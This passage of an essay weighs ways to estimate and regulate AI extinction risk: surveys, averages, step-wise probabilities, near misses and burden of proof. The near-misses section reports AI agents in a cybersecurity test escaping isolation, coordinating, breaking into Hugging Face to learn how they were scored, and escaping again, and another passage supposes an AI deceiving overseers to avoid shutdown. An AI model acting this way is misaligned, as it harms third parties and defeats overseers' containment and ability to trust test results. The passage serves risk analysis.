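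An hour of persuasion can also change people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after Soares argued at Harvard that advanced AI threatens human survival. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates.

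Asking AI models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the first of the 2023 questions to 241 models. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published, so their agreement adds little evidence.

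### What an average means

If we give the concerned and sceptical groups equal weight, the ordinary average of their estimates, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is about 1.5%. A project with a 5% limit would therefore fail if we used the ordinary average but pass if we used the geometric mean.

The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected harm if the weights represent how likely each group's estimate is to be correct. But nearly all of the 10% then comes from the concerned group's estimate. The average falls below 1% only if we give the concerned group less than a 4.4% chance of being right. The result therefore depends mainly on how much weight that group deserves, which we can't determine by averaging.

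The median gives extreme answers less influence than the mean does, which is why the median in the 2023 survey was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. That is a good reason to use medians for questions about prices or test scores, but a weaker reason to use them for extinction, where a minority might have noticed a danger that most people have missed.

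An average estimate of 10% also doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. If everyone thinks the risk is 10%, they may have little left to learn from one another. But if half think it is 20% and half think it is close to zero, research showing which half is right would be extremely valuable.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the limit. Spread over about 75 years, the annual risk is roughly 1 in 60,000 on the sceptical estimate and about 0.3% on the concerned one. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public falls between them, so the two groups would disagree about whether AI meets it. Both estimates are far above the neutral F–N line's limit of one in 800 billion and far below Bostrom's 97%.

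### Estimating one step at a time

Analysts can also divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Irving considers what AI would be able to do, what would motivate it and how people would act. This makes disagreements easier to locate, but small differences at each step can produce a large difference in the result. If a catastrophe requires five steps, someone who gives each an 80% chance gets an overall probability of 33%, while someone who gives each a 50% chance gets 3%.

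Each step's probability must also be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 1% of the time, but if the same trick defeats both, they fail together 10% of the time. An AI that has already deceived its overseers is probably better than average at avoiding a shutdown, so multiplying separate estimates could greatly understate the danger. The calculation also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has imagined. Ord and colleagues' formula can allow for such gaps, but somebody still has to guess how large they are.

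The main advantage of estimating the probability in steps is that evidence about one step can change the total. Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, someone who thought slow and rapid AI progress were equally likely would estimate a 6% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If new models made them 90% sure of rapid progress, their estimate would rise to about 9%.

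### Near misses

Near misses can provide evidence about the early steps toward a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he was at first unaware of some of the incident's more disturbing aspects.

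Suppose that before the break-in you thought there was a 10% chance that the company's methods for containing its agents were poor. If a break-in had a 50% chance of happening in a year with poor methods and a 5% chance with good ones, the incident should raise your estimate from 10% to about 53%. This is a large change, but poor containment is only one step towards a catastrophe.

The later steps remain almost as uncertain as before. In September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, two escapes without a catastrophe would only rule out a probability above 78% that an escape leads to catastrophe. The 700 agents don't count as 700 separate trials, because they acted together. Future agents may also be far more capable, so today's escapes are a poor sample of future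 ones.

Near misses are also hard to count. A company that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents, so a rise in reports could mean worse behaviour or better detection. Each incident may lower the future risk if it leads the company to improve its safeguards. Aviation authorities have recorded enough accidents and near misses to learn how often dangerous incidents end in accidents, but nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by AI.

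### False precision

Some people think a numerical limit would make guesses look more precise than they are. Klainerman considers it irresponsible to predict that human-level AI will soon kill everyone, and objects to sweeping predictions made with unwarranted certainty. Even people who give numbers often mean them loosely. Irving says of the 50% estimate, "I'm not claiming precision", and Axios says a 10% estimate may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

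A company could also misuse a numerical limit. When expert estimates range from 0.12% to 20%, a company facing a 1% limit could choose the experts whose estimates let it proceed. Capability thresholds partly avoid this problem because testers can check what a model does.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people can't avoid rough and disputed probabilities when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large set of trials to rely on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Without a stated probability, NASA would still have had to make that judgment, and it would have been harder to criticise.

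Many decisions also don't need a precise estimate. Gowers points out that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, whether the risk starts at 50% or 1%. The objection is strongest when someone uses a doubtful estimate just below a limit as proof that a project is safe.

### Who has to prove what

The other conclusion is that people who want to proceed should have to show that the risk is below the limit. Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, using an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without a substantial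 argument. They concluded that the safety report had not settled the question, not that the collider was dangerous.

For AI, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is again 1%. Critics couldn't prove that the risk from AI is above it, because they can't rule out the sceptics' 0.12%, and developers couldn't prove that the risk is below it, because they can't rule out 20%.

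There are good reasons to put the burden on developers. They know most about their systems, they profit from a release, and nobody can correct a mistake that causes extinction. Waiting for experts to agree may not work. Irving expects their basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, and therefore wants to pause development now.

But a burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and refusing a technology can also lead to deaths. Such a burden could also forbid harmless activities, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when an action has no plausible way of causing a disaster, refusing to act seems just as likely to cause one. This suggests that the burden should apply only once somebody has described a credible route to catastrophe, as people have for AI.

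The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. Taleb and colleagues demand near certainty, but a regulator could instead require every credible independent estimate to fall below the limit. If the limit were 1%, estimates ranging from 0.1% to 0.8% would meet this standard, even though the highest was eight times the lowest. Estimates ranging from 0.12% to 20% would fail it, although the true risk might still be below 1%.
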